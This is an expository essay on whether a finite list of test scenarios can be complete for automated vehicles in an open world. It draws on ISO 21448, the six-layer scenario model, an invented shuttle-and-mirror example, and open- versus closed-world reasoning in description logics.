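# Whether a finite list of scenarios can be complete in an open world

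## How finite lists of scenarios are used to argue that a system is safe

Scenario-based testing is a method for judging whether an automated vehicle is safe enough for public roads. Engineers draw up a finite list of traffic situations, such as a cyclist turning across the vehicle's path in the rain, and run the vehicle or its software through them in simulation, on a test track and on the road. They then use the results to argue that the vehicle will also behave safely in ordinary traffic. This argument depends on the premise that the list leaves out nothing that matters.

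People disagree about whether any finite list of scenarios can be complete. Real roads are an open context, which means that nobody has a full description of them and new kinds of things and behaviour can turn up. Some people argue from logic, philosophy and statistics that no list can be complete for such a context. Engineers mostly reply either that a list can be complete for a bounded part of the world, or that safety doesn't require a complete list.

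### From distance to scenarios

Car makers long tested prototypes by driving them for very long distances and recording what went wrong. This was workable, though expensive, for driver assistance, because a human stayed at the wheel and the tests mainly had to show that the human could correct the system. Without a driver, the tests have to support the whole claim of safety, and serious crashes are so rare per mile that the distances needed become impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a fatality rate no worse than that of human drivers. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) call this problem the "approval trap" in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*.

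The alternative is to stage difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes the key idea as deliberately varying the vehicle's operating scenarios. PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving, built a full method around this idea. Its engineers describe a scenario by parameters, then test different parameter values in simulation, on proving grounds and in the field. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the method is supposed to provide a structured basis for arguing that the tests cover the system's entire operating domain.

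*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) divides scenario-based testing into steps. Engineers first choose classes of scenario from expert knowledge, recorded traffic or both. They attach safety requirements to each class, derive test cases, run them and evaluate the outcome. The results then go into a wider safety argument. Ordinary road driving remains part of that argument. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews the known proposals for reducing the amount of driving needed and finds none that could replace it altogether.

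De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, name as the ultimate goal a database of all relevant scenarios that an automated vehicle has to cope with in the real world. What belongs in the database depends on what counts as relevant, and they concede that the term is subjective and that whoever composes a scenario typically judges what might matter. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), researchers asked practitioners at several companies about their testing. The practitioners worried about incomplete coverage, and none reported an established method for telling when coverage is sufficient.

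### Scenes, scenarios and three levels of detail

Most of the field takes its basic definitions from a 2015 paper by Simon Ulbrich and colleagues. A scene is a snapshot of the road and its surroundings, everything that moves, the actors' and observers' representations of themselves, and the relations among these. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with actions and events leading from one to the next. It may also specify goals, such as staying between the lane markings. A test case is a scenario with a criterion for passing or failing.

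A scenario is a description, so it leaves things out. In a note to its definition of a scene, ISO (2022), the international standards body, says that an all-encompassing scene can exist only in simulation, and that on a real road the vehicle and the human driver each have an incomplete and possibly mistaken picture of what is there.

Engineers need such descriptions at several levels of detail, because the people who analyse hazards work in ordinary language and a simulator needs numbers. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer proposed three levels, which are now standard:

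- A functional scenario is a description in words. Their example has a car following a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve.
- A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range of values. Here the parameters are the lane width, the radius of the curve and the positions of the two vehicles along the lane. "Follows" turns into a condition: the truck's position must be greater than the car's.
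- A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, say a lane 3.5 metres wide, a radius of 600 metres, the car at 40 metres and the truck at 90. Only concrete scenarios can be turned directly into tests.

The middle level has a simple mathematical form, which Neurohr and colleagues write out. Suppose that a logical scenario has n parameters and that the i-th may take any value in a range Vᵢ. The logical scenario then covers the space

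V = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ,

the set of all combinations of one value from each range, less any combinations that conditions like "the truck is ahead" rule out. A concrete scenario is a single point (v₁, …, vₙ) in that space. Each parameter is a dimension, one respect in which scenarios on the list are allowed to differ.

Speed, rainfall and distance vary continuously, so a single logical scenario usually contains infinitely many concrete ones. To get a finite list, engineers pick a finite set of values from each range. The number of combinations is the product of the sizes of those sets, so it grows quickly as parameters are added. Ten values for each of four parameters give 10,000 concrete scenarios, and ten values for each of ten parameters give ten billion.

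Any such selection leaves gaps between the chosen points, and a rare but dangerous combination can fall in one of them. To extend their results to untested points, engineers often assume smoothness, meaning that a slight change in the parameters changes the vehicle's behaviour only slightly. Neurohr and colleagues doubt that this holds for vehicles that use machine learning to interpret sensor data, since such systems are prone to misclassifying an object after a minor change in the input.

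There is also a more basic limit. Menzel and colleagues used only a handful of parameters so that the example would fit on the page, and they remark that a proper description of the word "truck" alone might need its dimensions, weight and engine power. Finer sampling of V doesn't help with this. An engineer who samples V ever more densely learns more about the dimensions already in it and nothing about a dimension that nobody included. (*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) draws a related distinction, between concrete scenarios at the level of trajectories and concrete scenarios at the level of attributes.)

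### Vocabularies and operating limits

To choose dimensions systematically, many engineers start from a scenario ontology, a finite, explicit vocabulary of kinds of things, their properties and their relations, from which they build scenarios. *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Experts write down what they know from traffic guidelines, functional descriptions and existing scenarios, and a combinatorial algorithm then generates a large set of test scenarios from the vocabulary. The algorithm produces more combinations than experts could practically write out by hand, but it uses only the entries that people gave it.

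The best-known structure for such a vocabulary is the six-layer model, which came out of PEGASUS and which Scholtes and colleagues extended from motorways to cities. Layer 1 contains the road network and the permanent objects that guide traffic, such as markings, signs and traffic lights. Layer 2 contains roadside structures, such as buildings and guardrails. Layer 3 covers temporary changes to the first two, such as roadworks, and layer 4 covers dynamic objects, including vehicles, pedestrians and animals. Layer 5 covers weather and light, and layer 6 covers digital information, such as messages between vehicles and the current state of a traffic light. A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands, layer 4 while it falls, and layer 3 once it lies across the road. The layers are categories, and someone still has to list what belongs in each. Scholtes and colleagues label their own table of example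 contents incomplete, and its entry for layer 4 ends with "miscellaneous objects" such as balls and coke cans. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) fills in the layers as a formal, machine-readable ontology of urban traffic.

A vocabulary of this sort could describe any road anywhere, but few developers want to promise that their system will work on all of them. They instead state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to work, which might be motorways in daylight without snow. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the definition from SAE J3016, the industry's standard terminology. The definition covers conditions "including, but not limited to" environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic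 or road features. Of the five levels of driving automation, only the highest, full automation, has an unlimited ODD.

The ODD sets limits on where and when the vehicle drives, and scenarios describe what may happen to it within those limits. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes listing every conceivable driving situation as impossible, and calls instead for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios. The engineer must then decide which scenarios are "essential", which takes much the same judgement as deciding which are "relevant".

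### Known and unknown scenarios

In engineering, the question of completeness arises most clearly in the international standard ISO 21448, which deals with harm from a system that works as built but is inadequate to its situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken component or a programming error. ISO 21448 gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The system had a weakness in recognising objects, and some circumstance around the sign exposed it. ISO calls this circumstance a triggering condition, and calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such weaknesses the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

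The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 contains the known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 the known hazardous ones, area 3 the unknown hazardous ones, and area 4 the unknown ones that are not hazardous. A scenario counts as hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour in the system under study, so the same scenario can be hazardous for one vehicle but not for another with a better camera.

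Developers can test a known hazardous scenario (area 2), estimate its risk, and then improve the system or restrict its use. They can't do this for the unknown hazardous scenarios in area 3, so they have to show by statistical testing that the risk is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. Betschinske and colleagues list exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests among the methods the standard recommends for area 3. A hazardous scenario discovered through such driving moves from area 3 to area 2 and joins the list. The risk that remains after all these measures is the residual risk, which includes the risk from situations nobody has identified. It is harder to measure how much risk is left in area 3. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard suggests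 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but provides no metric for the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability.

Completeness matters because of area 3. If a list contained every scenario the vehicle could meet, in enough detail for each test result to carry over to the road, area 3 would be empty and the tests could support the safety argument by themselves. If the list is incomplete, a perfect score on it puts no upper limit on the danger in area 3, and the developers need a further argument about what they have missed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that ISO 21448 expects repeated rounds of experiment and discovery, yet assumes that developers can arrive at complete-enough specifications before they deploy the vehicle.

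### A shuttle and a mirror

An invented example makes that presumption easier to examine. A driverless shuttle runs on a fixed loop through a town. Its engineers describe every encounter with another road user along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Road section | depot exit, straight street, zebra crossing, junction with lights, roundabout, bus stop | 6 |
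| Time of day | day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Rain | dry, light rain, heavy rain | 3 |
| Kind of road user | pedestrian, cyclist, car, lorry | 4 |
| Speed of road user | standing, walking pace (up to 7 km/h), 7 to 20 km/h, 20 to 40 km/h, above 40 km/h | 5 |

The list has 6 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 1,080 cells. Each cell is in effect a small logical scenario, because it leaves open details such as the road user's exact path and distance from the shuttle. Some cells cannot occur, including the 54 that pair a pedestrian with a speed above 40 km/h. Suppose that the engineers run several concrete scenarios for every cell that can occur, some in simulation and some on a closed track, and that the shuttle passes them all. The list would be small by the standards of the field, but the route is fixed, the shuttle is slow, and the engineers have tested everything on the list.

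One dry afternoon, a man carries a large mirror across the straight street, holding it upright between himself and the approaching shuttle. The mirror hides most of his body, so the camera image shows a patch of reflected road and sky where it should show a person. The shuttle's lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, does little better. The glass reflects most of the light away at an angle, and any pulse that returns by way of another object makes that object appear in the wrong place. A program that has learned to recognise people by their shape is left with only a pair of shoes and some fingers.

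He still fits a cell in the engineers' list, as a pedestrian at walking pace on the straight street, in dry weather, by day. The shuttle has passed every test in that cell. But he is so hard to detect because of what he is carrying and how it reflects light, which none of the list's five dimensions records.

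## What it means for a list of scenarios to be complete

The man with the mirror fits a cell on the engineers' list, so an engineer could fairly call the list complete. A critic could also fairly call it incomplete, because the passed tests in that cell are poor evidence that the shuttle will stop for him. They would be using "complete" for two different properties. People who write about scenario lists use the word for at least five, some much easier to achieve than others.

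### A class for every situation

The easiest kind of completeness to achieve is exhaustive classification, which requires only that every situation fall into at least one class. The shuttle's list doesn't quite meet this requirement, because a horse and rider are not a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car or a lorry, and a snowy morning is neither dry nor rainy. The engineers can fix this by adding the value "everything else" to both dimensions. The list then grows to 6 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 1,800 cells, and every encounter on the loop has one. This follows from logic alone and requires no knowledge of traffic, since a thing either belongs to one of the named classes or doesn't.

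Engineers often assume that a list of scenarios is complete, which is reasonable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) assumes that every possible scenario in an operational design domain belongs to some category. It adds that this assumption doesn't limit the method, though covering every scenario might take many categories.

A classification can be exhaustive and still provide little information, as an experiment by de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) shows in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways and sorted them into ten categories, such as "cut-in in front of ego vehicle", where the ego vehicle is the one whose drive is under study. About 75% of the moments in the data fell under at least one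 category. Adding an eleventh category, for an ego vehicle with no vehicle ahead of it, would raise the figure to 100%. Replacing all the categories with just two, driving on a motorway and driving anywhere else, would also give 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a list with full coverage can still miss important information, such as the path of a relevant road user.

People who maintain medical vocabularies have long dealt with catch-all classes, and some want to eliminate them. Cimino, in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, argues against terms of the form "not elsewhere classified". Such a term can only be defined by exclusion, so its meaning changes whenever somebody adds a term elsewhere in the vocabulary, and old records become hard to interpret. *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures* describes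 another ambiguity in health records, where "other" at the end of a list may mean either any type not listed above it or any type at all.

The shuttle's engineers would have the same problem if they tested "everything else" with a horse and rider. They could tick the cell, but they would have learned nothing about a wheelie bin rolling downhill, which belongs to the same class. If they later gave horses a value of their own, the pass would still be recorded under "everything else", which would no longer include the horse and rider they tested.

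Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, require positive rules for sorting traffic into categories. Their example of a bad rule divides road users into vehicles and non-vehicles, because a new kind of road user could be counted as a "non-vehicle" without anyone noticing that it was new. With positive rules, it would fit no category, so the engineers would at least find out that their list has a gap. The paper allows an exception where someone can prove that a division like vehicle/non-vehicle is good enough for the system in question.

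Exhaustive classification is useful for accounting. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, apply it to incidents instead of situations. They set a maximum frequency for each severity of outcome and divide incidents into types, such as a collision at under 10 km/h with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. They make the types complete by definition, so every conceivable incident counts against some limit. That is enough for accounting, which only requires that no incident goes uncounted. They don't claim the same completeness for situations, and call enumerating the relevant ones intractable.

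### Situations that carry the same risk

A test result carries over to the road only if the situations under one label are about equally dangerous. Otherwise, a pass in one of them is no guide to the rest. A description is sufficient when it meets this condition, which has a short formal definition.

Let w be a particular situation on the road, in full physical detail at the moment it begins, and let φ(w) be the description that the list assigns to it. On the shuttle's list, φ(w) is a cell. What happens next is still partly a matter of chance, for example in what the pedestrian does, so each situation has some probability of harm when a given system s meets it. Write this as P(harm | w). The description φ is sufficient for s within ε if

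|P(harm | w) − P(harm | w′)| ≤ ε whenever φ(w) = φ(w′).

In words, any two situations with the same description carry the same risk, give or take ε.

An exhaustive list can fail this condition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000,000 when a man walks across the straight street with empty hands, and 1 in 20 when he carries the mirror. Both situations have the description "straight street, day, dry, pedestrian, walking pace". Their risks differ by just under 0.05, so the description isn't sufficient for any ε much smaller than that, and an ε of 0.05 is useless for a vehicle that passes pedestrians all day. Adding the value "everything else" doesn't help, because the man is already classed as a pedestrian. Repeating the test doesn't help either. If the engineers ran the cell 10,000 times with empty-handed volunteers, they would have a 99% chance of seeing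 no harm.

Philosophers of science call the strict version of this condition, with ε = 0, homogeneity. In *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, Wesley Salmon calls a class A homogeneous with respect to an attribute B if no set of properties divides A in a relevant way. A division is relevant if, for some property C in the set, P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). In the cell of pedestrians at walking pace, carrying a mirror is such a property because it changes the probability of harm. Salmon insists that a class is not homogeneous merely because we don't know how to divide it or find it impractical to do so.

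However varied the world is, there is always a finite classification of situations that is both exhaustive and sufficient. The strongest form of the sceptical claim is therefore flawed. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Salmon's work, puts two configurations of the predictive variables in the same cell when they give the outcome the same probability. One can classify situations in a similar way, with a small tolerance. The first class contains all situations with a harm probability between 0 and 0.0001, the second contains those between 0.0001 and 0.0002, and so on up to 1, which makes 10,000 classes. Every situation then belongs to a class, and no two situations in the same class differ in risk by more than 0.0001.

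Nobody can use such a list, though, because an engineer would have to know how dangerous a situation is before sorting it into one of these classes, and the tests were meant to determine that. A useful list has to describe situations in terms that people can apply beforehand, such as speed and rainfall. The claim worth arguing about is therefore the narrower one that no finite vocabulary of such terms, chosen in advance, gives a sufficient description for an open context.

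### The system that the list is for

The probability in the definition is specific to a particular system s, so a description can be sufficient for one vehicle and insufficient for another on the same road. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of metal structures, which may matter a great deal to a vehicle that senses its surroundings by radar. Heat radiation may not matter to that vehicle at all, as long as it has no heat sensor and the heat doesn't disturb the sensors it has. Glasmacher and colleagues make a similar point about colour. Radar cannot detect colour, so leaving it out does not make a list incomplete for a function that relies on radar. If the manufacturer then adds a camera, a pedestrian in a grey coat against a grey wall may need a separate cell.

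Poddey and colleagues conclude that no model of reality is complete in general. A model can only be complete enough for a certain purpose in a certain context, and which parts of the context matter depends on how engineers build the system.

This makes the engineers' task smaller, since they need to describe only what affects their own vehicle. But they have to find out what that is, which can be hard when perception is learned. Glasmacher and colleagues avoid this difficulty in the worked example of their method by assuming a generic vehicle that responds only to how other road users move, and setting perception problems aside. Such a vehicle would treat the man with the mirror as an ordinary pedestrian. The shuttle's five dimensions would cover what affects this vehicle much better than they cover what affects the shuttle.

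### Dimensions and coverage

A list can be insufficient because its values are too coarse. For example, "walking pace" covers speeds up to 7 km/h, but a frail pedestrian at 2 km/h may be in more danger than a brisk one at 6 km/h. The engineers can fix this by dividing the range more finely, but that doesn't add a missing dimension. So it helps to define completeness separately for dimensions. A set of dimensions is complete, for a system s and within ε, if the exact values on all its dimensions together form a sufficient description.

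Once someone has fixed the dimensions, coverage is the share of the resulting space of values that the tests represent. Glasmacher and colleagues build their terminology on this contrast between completeness and coverage. They apply "complete" to a scenario concept, a scheme that structures traffic into predefined categories for a stated scope and purpose. A concept is sufficiently complete for a use case, which includes the operational design domain and the system under test, if it adequately captures all the relevant driving situations. They define coverage as the quantifiable extent to which a set of scenarios or parameters represents a defined domain or a predefined set of scenarios. Because sufficient completeness is binary, a claim such as "x percent of scenarios are covered" makes sense only for coverage.

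In their definition of completeness, "all" requires exhaustive classification and "adequately" requires something like sufficient description. The use case determines how much risk may vary before a description stops being adequate, and ε expresses that limit as a number. Once ε is fixed, sufficiency is binary too, as they would want. Sufficiency could also be measured by degree, as the smallest ε that a list achieves. But that number depends on the worst pair of situations in any cell, including situations nobody has thought of, so the tests can't determine it.

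De Gelder and colleagues make a similar distinction but define completeness slightly differently. For them, coverage is the extent to which data capture the aspects of interest, and completeness is the extent to which the data are free of missing values, so completeness is a matter of degree. They caution that data can have high coverage and still have large omissions, for example when the paths of some road users are absent from the recordings. They offer metrics for coverage but leave the measurement of completeness to future work. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a systematic literature review, finds that the coverage of methods that group scenarios by similarity also depends on whether the feature vectors, the predefined numbers that describe each scenario, are complete.

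The shuttle engineers tested every cell that can occur on their original list of 1,080, so their coverage was 100%. Suppose that after the afternoon with the mirror they add a sixth dimension, "carrying something that hides the body", with the values yes and no. The number of cells doubles to 2,160 and coverage drops to about half, although the shuttle is no more dangerous than before. The old figure measured only how much the engineers had tested of a space they had chosen themselves, so a dimension missing from that space could not lower it.

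### Small enough to ignore

An engineer might accept a list that misses some situations if they are unlikely enough. For a chosen δ, a list is complete in probability if the situations it leaves out have a total probability below δ.

Together with sufficiency, this gives an upper limit on risk. Suppose that the engineers have measured the risk of at least one situation in every cell, and that the highest value they found is r. If the description is sufficient within ε, no listed situation carries a risk above r + ε. An unlisted situation might cause harm every time, but fewer than a fraction δ of all encounters are of that sort. So for a random encounter

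P(harm) ≤ r + ε + δ.

All three terms have to be small. If the engineers want to promise less than one harmful encounter in a million, a δ of one in a thousand is too large, however good the tests were.

To use the formula, the engineers must also decide whether the man with the mirror counts as listed. If "unlisted" means "fits no cell", he is listed, and ε has to be about 0.05 to cover him, which makes the bound useless. It is better to count him as unlisted, along with everyone else who fits a cell but whose risk is very different from that of the people tested there. Then ε can stay small and only δ grows. If someone carries a mirror across the street once in ten million encounters, δ grows by one ten-millionth. One oddity this rare hardly affects the bound, but many of them could, as could one that becomes common. Counting them is hard because the engineers would have to estimate how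 often people turn up with features that the list doesn't record.

Methods that use recorded traffic usually measure completeness by category. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to sort motorway recordings into categories. They then calculated how many scenarios a dataset must contain for 95% confidence that it includes every category more frequent than a given threshold. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the dataset needed about 3,900 scenarios when there were 64 categories and about 36,000 when there were 253.

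Completeness above a frequency threshold is weaker than completeness in probability, because the threshold applies to each category separately. If 5,000 kinds of event each had a frequency of 1 in 500,000, all of them would fall below a threshold of 1 in 100,000, but together they would make up 1% of traffic.

The figures also show that fewer categories need less data, so anyone who wants to call a dataset complete has a reason to keep the number low. But Roßberg and colleagues point out that too few categories may put dissimilar scenarios together, and they know of no reliable metric for the right number. This kind of completeness is easier to reach when the description is less sufficient. In the extreme, a list with the single category "traffic" would be complete after one observation.

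Like sufficiency, δ depends on the system as well as on the road. Warg and colleagues observe that an automated vehicle's earlier decisions affect which situations it gets into. A shuttle that slows down early whenever its view is poor will meet a different mix of situations from one that doesn't, so the same list may leave out more for one shuttle than for the other.

### At a date, or for the life of the system

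A list can have any of these properties at one time and lose it later. Neurohr and colleagues note that a set of scenario classes may be complete when engineers draw it up but incomplete by the time they deploy the vehicle. Possible causes they mention are new kinds of vehicle, new traffic regulations, and changes in how people drive in response to automated vehicles. Glasmacher and colleagues say their own method has the same limitation, because an argument for completeness rests on what people know about traffic when they make it. They therefore call for regular comparison with current traffic and updates where necessary.

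Saying that a list is complete on a given date is thus different from saying that it will stay complete for the life of the system. The second claim is partly a prediction about what people will build, carry and ride over the next ten or fifteen years. If the engineers revise the shuttle's list every month, it might be complete on each revision day and incomplete on some of the days in between. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly they notice a change and what the shuttle does in the meantime. A software update to the shuttle can also make an old description insufficient, even if nothing on the street has changed, because sufficiency depends on the system.

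### Factors that nobody can name

A defender of a list may challenge a critic to name a factor it is missing. If the critic names one, the defender adds it and repeats the challenge. When the critic runs out of suggestions, the defender declares the list complete.

A concept from Rescher's *Vagueness* (2008) explains why the challenge is unfair. He calls a predicate F vagrant if something has the property F but no specifically identified thing does. In symbols, (∃u)Fu is true, while Fu₀ is false for every identified u₀. One of his examples is being a person whom everyone has utterly forgotten. There surely are such people, but anyone who identified one would have remembered them. Rescher expresses the difference through the order of two operators, where K stands for "it is known that". We can know that something or other is F, which is K(∃x)Fx, but we cannot know of any particular thing that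 it is F, which would be (∃x)KFx.

If a factor counts as listed once anyone, including a critic, has identified it, then nobody can give an example of the predicate "is a factor that affects the shuttle's risk and that nobody has yet listed", because naming the factor lists it. The critic would therefore fail the challenge whether there were ten thousand such factors or none, so the failure is no evidence that there are none. Rescher warns against inferring that a thing doesn't exist from the fact that nobody can specify it.

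The critic still has to show that there are unlisted factors, because a predicate is vagrant only if it applies to something. We know there are forgotten people because far more people have lived than anyone has records of. But the impossibility of giving an example of an unlisted factor is no evidence that one exists, since it would be just as impossible if there were none.

The critic can do better with the past tense. "Unlisted last year and listed since" is an ordinary predicate, and the mirror is an example of it. A long record of such additions is some reason to expect more, though how much more is a statistical question. Apart from that, the critic has to argue on general grounds that something must be missing. There are several arguments of this kind, and they attack different senses of completeness:

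| Argument | Sense it attacks | How |
|---|---|---|
| The open-world assumption in logic | Exhaustive classification by named kinds | Further kinds remain possible unless someone adds a covering axiom, which states that the listed kinds are the only ones |
| The qualification and frame problems | Sufficient description | An action that is safe in one situation may fail in another with the same description, because of a condition that nobody wrote down |
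| Open texture | Exhaustive classification by positive rules | An unforeseen thing may neither clearly fit a class nor clearly fall outside it |
| The variety and change of the world | Completeness of the dimensions, and completeness for the life of the system | New kinds of things can differ in respects that no dimension records |
| Heavy-tailed rare events | Completeness in probability | Very many rare kinds of event can keep δ large even after a great deal of driving |

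## What the open-world assumption in logic does and does not imply

Engineers write many scenario ontologies in formal logics that use the open-world assumption, which treats a statement that doesn't follow from the record as unknown rather than false. The assumption is a rule for drawing inferences, and the rule would be the same however simple traffic was. It therefore doesn't imply that every such ontology must be incomplete, though that may be true.

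### Two ways to read a gap in a record

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, defined the open-world and closed-world assumptions for programs that answer questions by deduction from a database. Under the open-world assumption, the program gives only the answers that it can prove from the database, DB. Under the closed-world assumption, it also uses its failures to find a proof. Whenever it cannot prove a basic fact P(c), which applies a predicate P to one or more named things c, it takes that fact to be false. In effect it reasons from the larger set

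DB ∪ {¬P(c) : DB ⊬ P(c)},

where ¬ means "not" and ⊬ means "does not prove".

One of Reiter's examples is a database of four teachers and three students. It records that teacher a teaches students A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If asked who does not teach B, a program using the closed-world assumption answers c and d. Under the open-world assumption, it names nobody, because nothing in the database proves that any teacher doesn't teach B. Someone would have to enter the eight negative facts as well as the four positive ones. The imbalance is usually far greater in larger databases, so the closed-world assumption saves a great deal of work.

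The closed-world assumption is often reasonable. If an airline's database doesn't list Air Canada flight 103 as flying from Vancouver to Toulouse, a customer can safely infer that the flight doesn't go there. But Reiter stresses that the convention assumes complete knowledge of the domain. An AI textbook calls the same idea the *Complete Knowledge Assumption*.

Description logics, a family of languages for writing ontologies, use the open-world assumption. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012) explain it through models in *A Description Logic Primer*. A model of an ontology O is a possible state of affairs in which every statement in O is true. A statement α follows from O, written O ⊨ α, if α is true in every model of O. If α is true in some models and false in others, then neither α nor ¬α follows, and α is unknown.

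Such an ontology usually has two parts, the TBox and the ABox. The TBox holds general axioms about the structure of the domain, so Baader, Horrocks and colleagues compare it to a database schema in *An Introduction to Description Logic*. The ABox holds facts about a concrete situation. For the shuttle, "every cyclist is a road user" belongs in the TBox, and "the thing at the bus stop is a cyclist" belongs in the ABox. The open-world assumption applies to both. Baader and Nutt illustrate it with an ABox that records only that Harry is a child of Peter. In a database, that single entry would mean that Peter has one child. The ABox leaves open whether Peter has other children, and to rule them out an engineer must add that he has at most one child.

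### Is the road clear?

Suppose that the shuttle's perception software has recorded two things on the straight street, a parked van and a lamp post. The planning software then asks whether the scene s contains a pedestrian. In a description logic, the query is whether

O ⊨ (∃has_traffic_entity.Pedestrian)(s),

or in words, whether it follows that at least one thing in s is a pedestrian. It doesn't follow, because nothing in the record entails it.

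The only objects in Reiter's databases are the named ones, here the van and the lamp post. The program cannot prove that either is a pedestrian, so under the closed-world assumption it reports that there is no pedestrian and that the road is clear.

Under the open-world assumption, the program has to allow for every model. In some models the street contains only the van and the lamp post, and in others it also contains a pedestrian whom the record doesn't mention. The query is true in some models and false in others, so the answer is "unknown". Krötzsch and colleagues point out that models may contain many unnamed individuals, and that forgetting this leads to many modelling errors.

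*Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, by Westhofen and colleagues, describes a case in which a machine-learning system fails to detect a person near the road because of the odd shape of their carnival costume. The record therefore contains no traffic participant. A reasoner, a program that derives consequences from an ontology, can't derive from this record that a participant is present, but under the open-world assumption it won't derive that nobody is there either. If the planning software then checks whether the road is known to be free of vulnerable road users, the answer will be no.

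This answer is better than a database's report of an empty street, but the advantage is limited because the reasoner gives the same answer when the street really is empty. It can report a clear road only if its record includes a statement that the van and the lamp post are the only things there. The perception system would have to supply that statement, and a system that overlooked the costume would supply a false one. A shuttle that waited for proof from its record would never leave the depot, so its designers must at some point let it treat "nothing detected" as "nothing there". They can make this safer, for instance by requiring camera and lidar to agree, but the shuttle would still be relying on a closed-world assumption.

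### Missing facts and missing concepts

The ontology in the carnival case already has a class for the person in costume, who is a traffic participant. The record lacks only a fact, and the open-world assumption is a rule about missing facts. The claim that no ontology can be complete is mainly about kinds and properties that the ontology has no term for.

Every description-logic ontology uses finite sets of names for individuals, classes and relations. Krötzsch and colleagues note that people usually treat these sets as fixed for a given application. The α in the definition above is a statement built from these names. If the shuttle's ontology has no name for carrying a mirror, then "this man carries a mirror" isn't a statement in its language, so it isn't among the statements whose truth the ontology leaves unknown. Nobody can ask the reasoner about it until somebody adds the name.

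Engineers can refer to some things outside the listed classes. For example, ¬Pedestrian ⊓ ¬Cyclist ⊓ ¬Car ⊓ ¬Lorry, where ⊓ means "and", describes anything that belongs to none of the four. Unless an axiom forbids it, the ontology has models that contain such things, so it allows for a horse and rider. But two pedestrians, one with a mirror and one without, can be alike in every class and relation the ontology names. No expression in the language can then distinguish them, so none of the reasoner's answers, including "unknown", can depend on the mirror.

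An engineer also can't add the warning "there is a relevant property that this ontology does not name". Most description logics are fragments of first-order logic, which allows quantifying over individuals but not over properties, and the warning would also have to refer to the ontology's own vocabulary. People can therefore raise missing concepts as open questions only when discussing the ontology, not within it.

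An ontology that is incomplete under the open-world assumption stays incomplete under the closed-world assumption. Westhofen and colleagues use the open-world assumption for their ontology, and they class the scenario framework of de Gelder and colleagues as one for closed-world descriptions. If engineers read the Westhofen ontology under the closed-world assumption instead, many answers would change from "unknown" to "no". But the file would contain the same classes and properties, so it would still leave out the man carrying a mirror across the street.

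### Covering axioms

The open-world assumption doesn't even stop engineers from writing into an ontology that its classes are exhaustive. They do this with a covering axiom. For the shuttle's road users it would be

RoadUser ⊑ Pedestrian ⊔ Cyclist ⊔ Car ⊔ Lorry,

where ⊑ means "is included in" and ⊔ means "or". Every model must now put each road user in at least one of the four classes.

The axiom is false, since people ride horses, but the reasoner doesn't detect this when a horse and rider turn up. If the software records them as a road user h and assigns no class, the reasoner infers that h is a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car or a lorry, though it can't tell which. Reiter has a harmless example of the same inference. If everybody is in city B or city V, and the database doesn't record where c is, the open-world answer is that c is in one or the other. A database constraint would raise an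 error for h, and Krötzsch and colleagues warn that people very often mistake axioms for such constraints. The ontology becomes inconsistent only when somebody records that h belongs to none of the four classes, and to do that they must already have noticed the gap in the list.

The closed-world assumption would raise an alarm immediately, but an indiscriminate one. The program can't prove that h is a pedestrian, so it assumes that h isn't, and it does the same for the other three classes. Together these assumptions contradict the axiom. Reiter shows the problem with the smallest possible database, "Pa or Pb", from which neither Pa nor Pb follows. He proves that it can't arise if every statement has the restricted "Horn" form, with at most one unnegated part, but a covering axiom with two or more classes doesn't have that form. The same contradiction would arise for an ordinary cyclist whom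 the camera had not yet classified. (Circumscription, a later technique for reasoning from gaps in a record, avoids it.)

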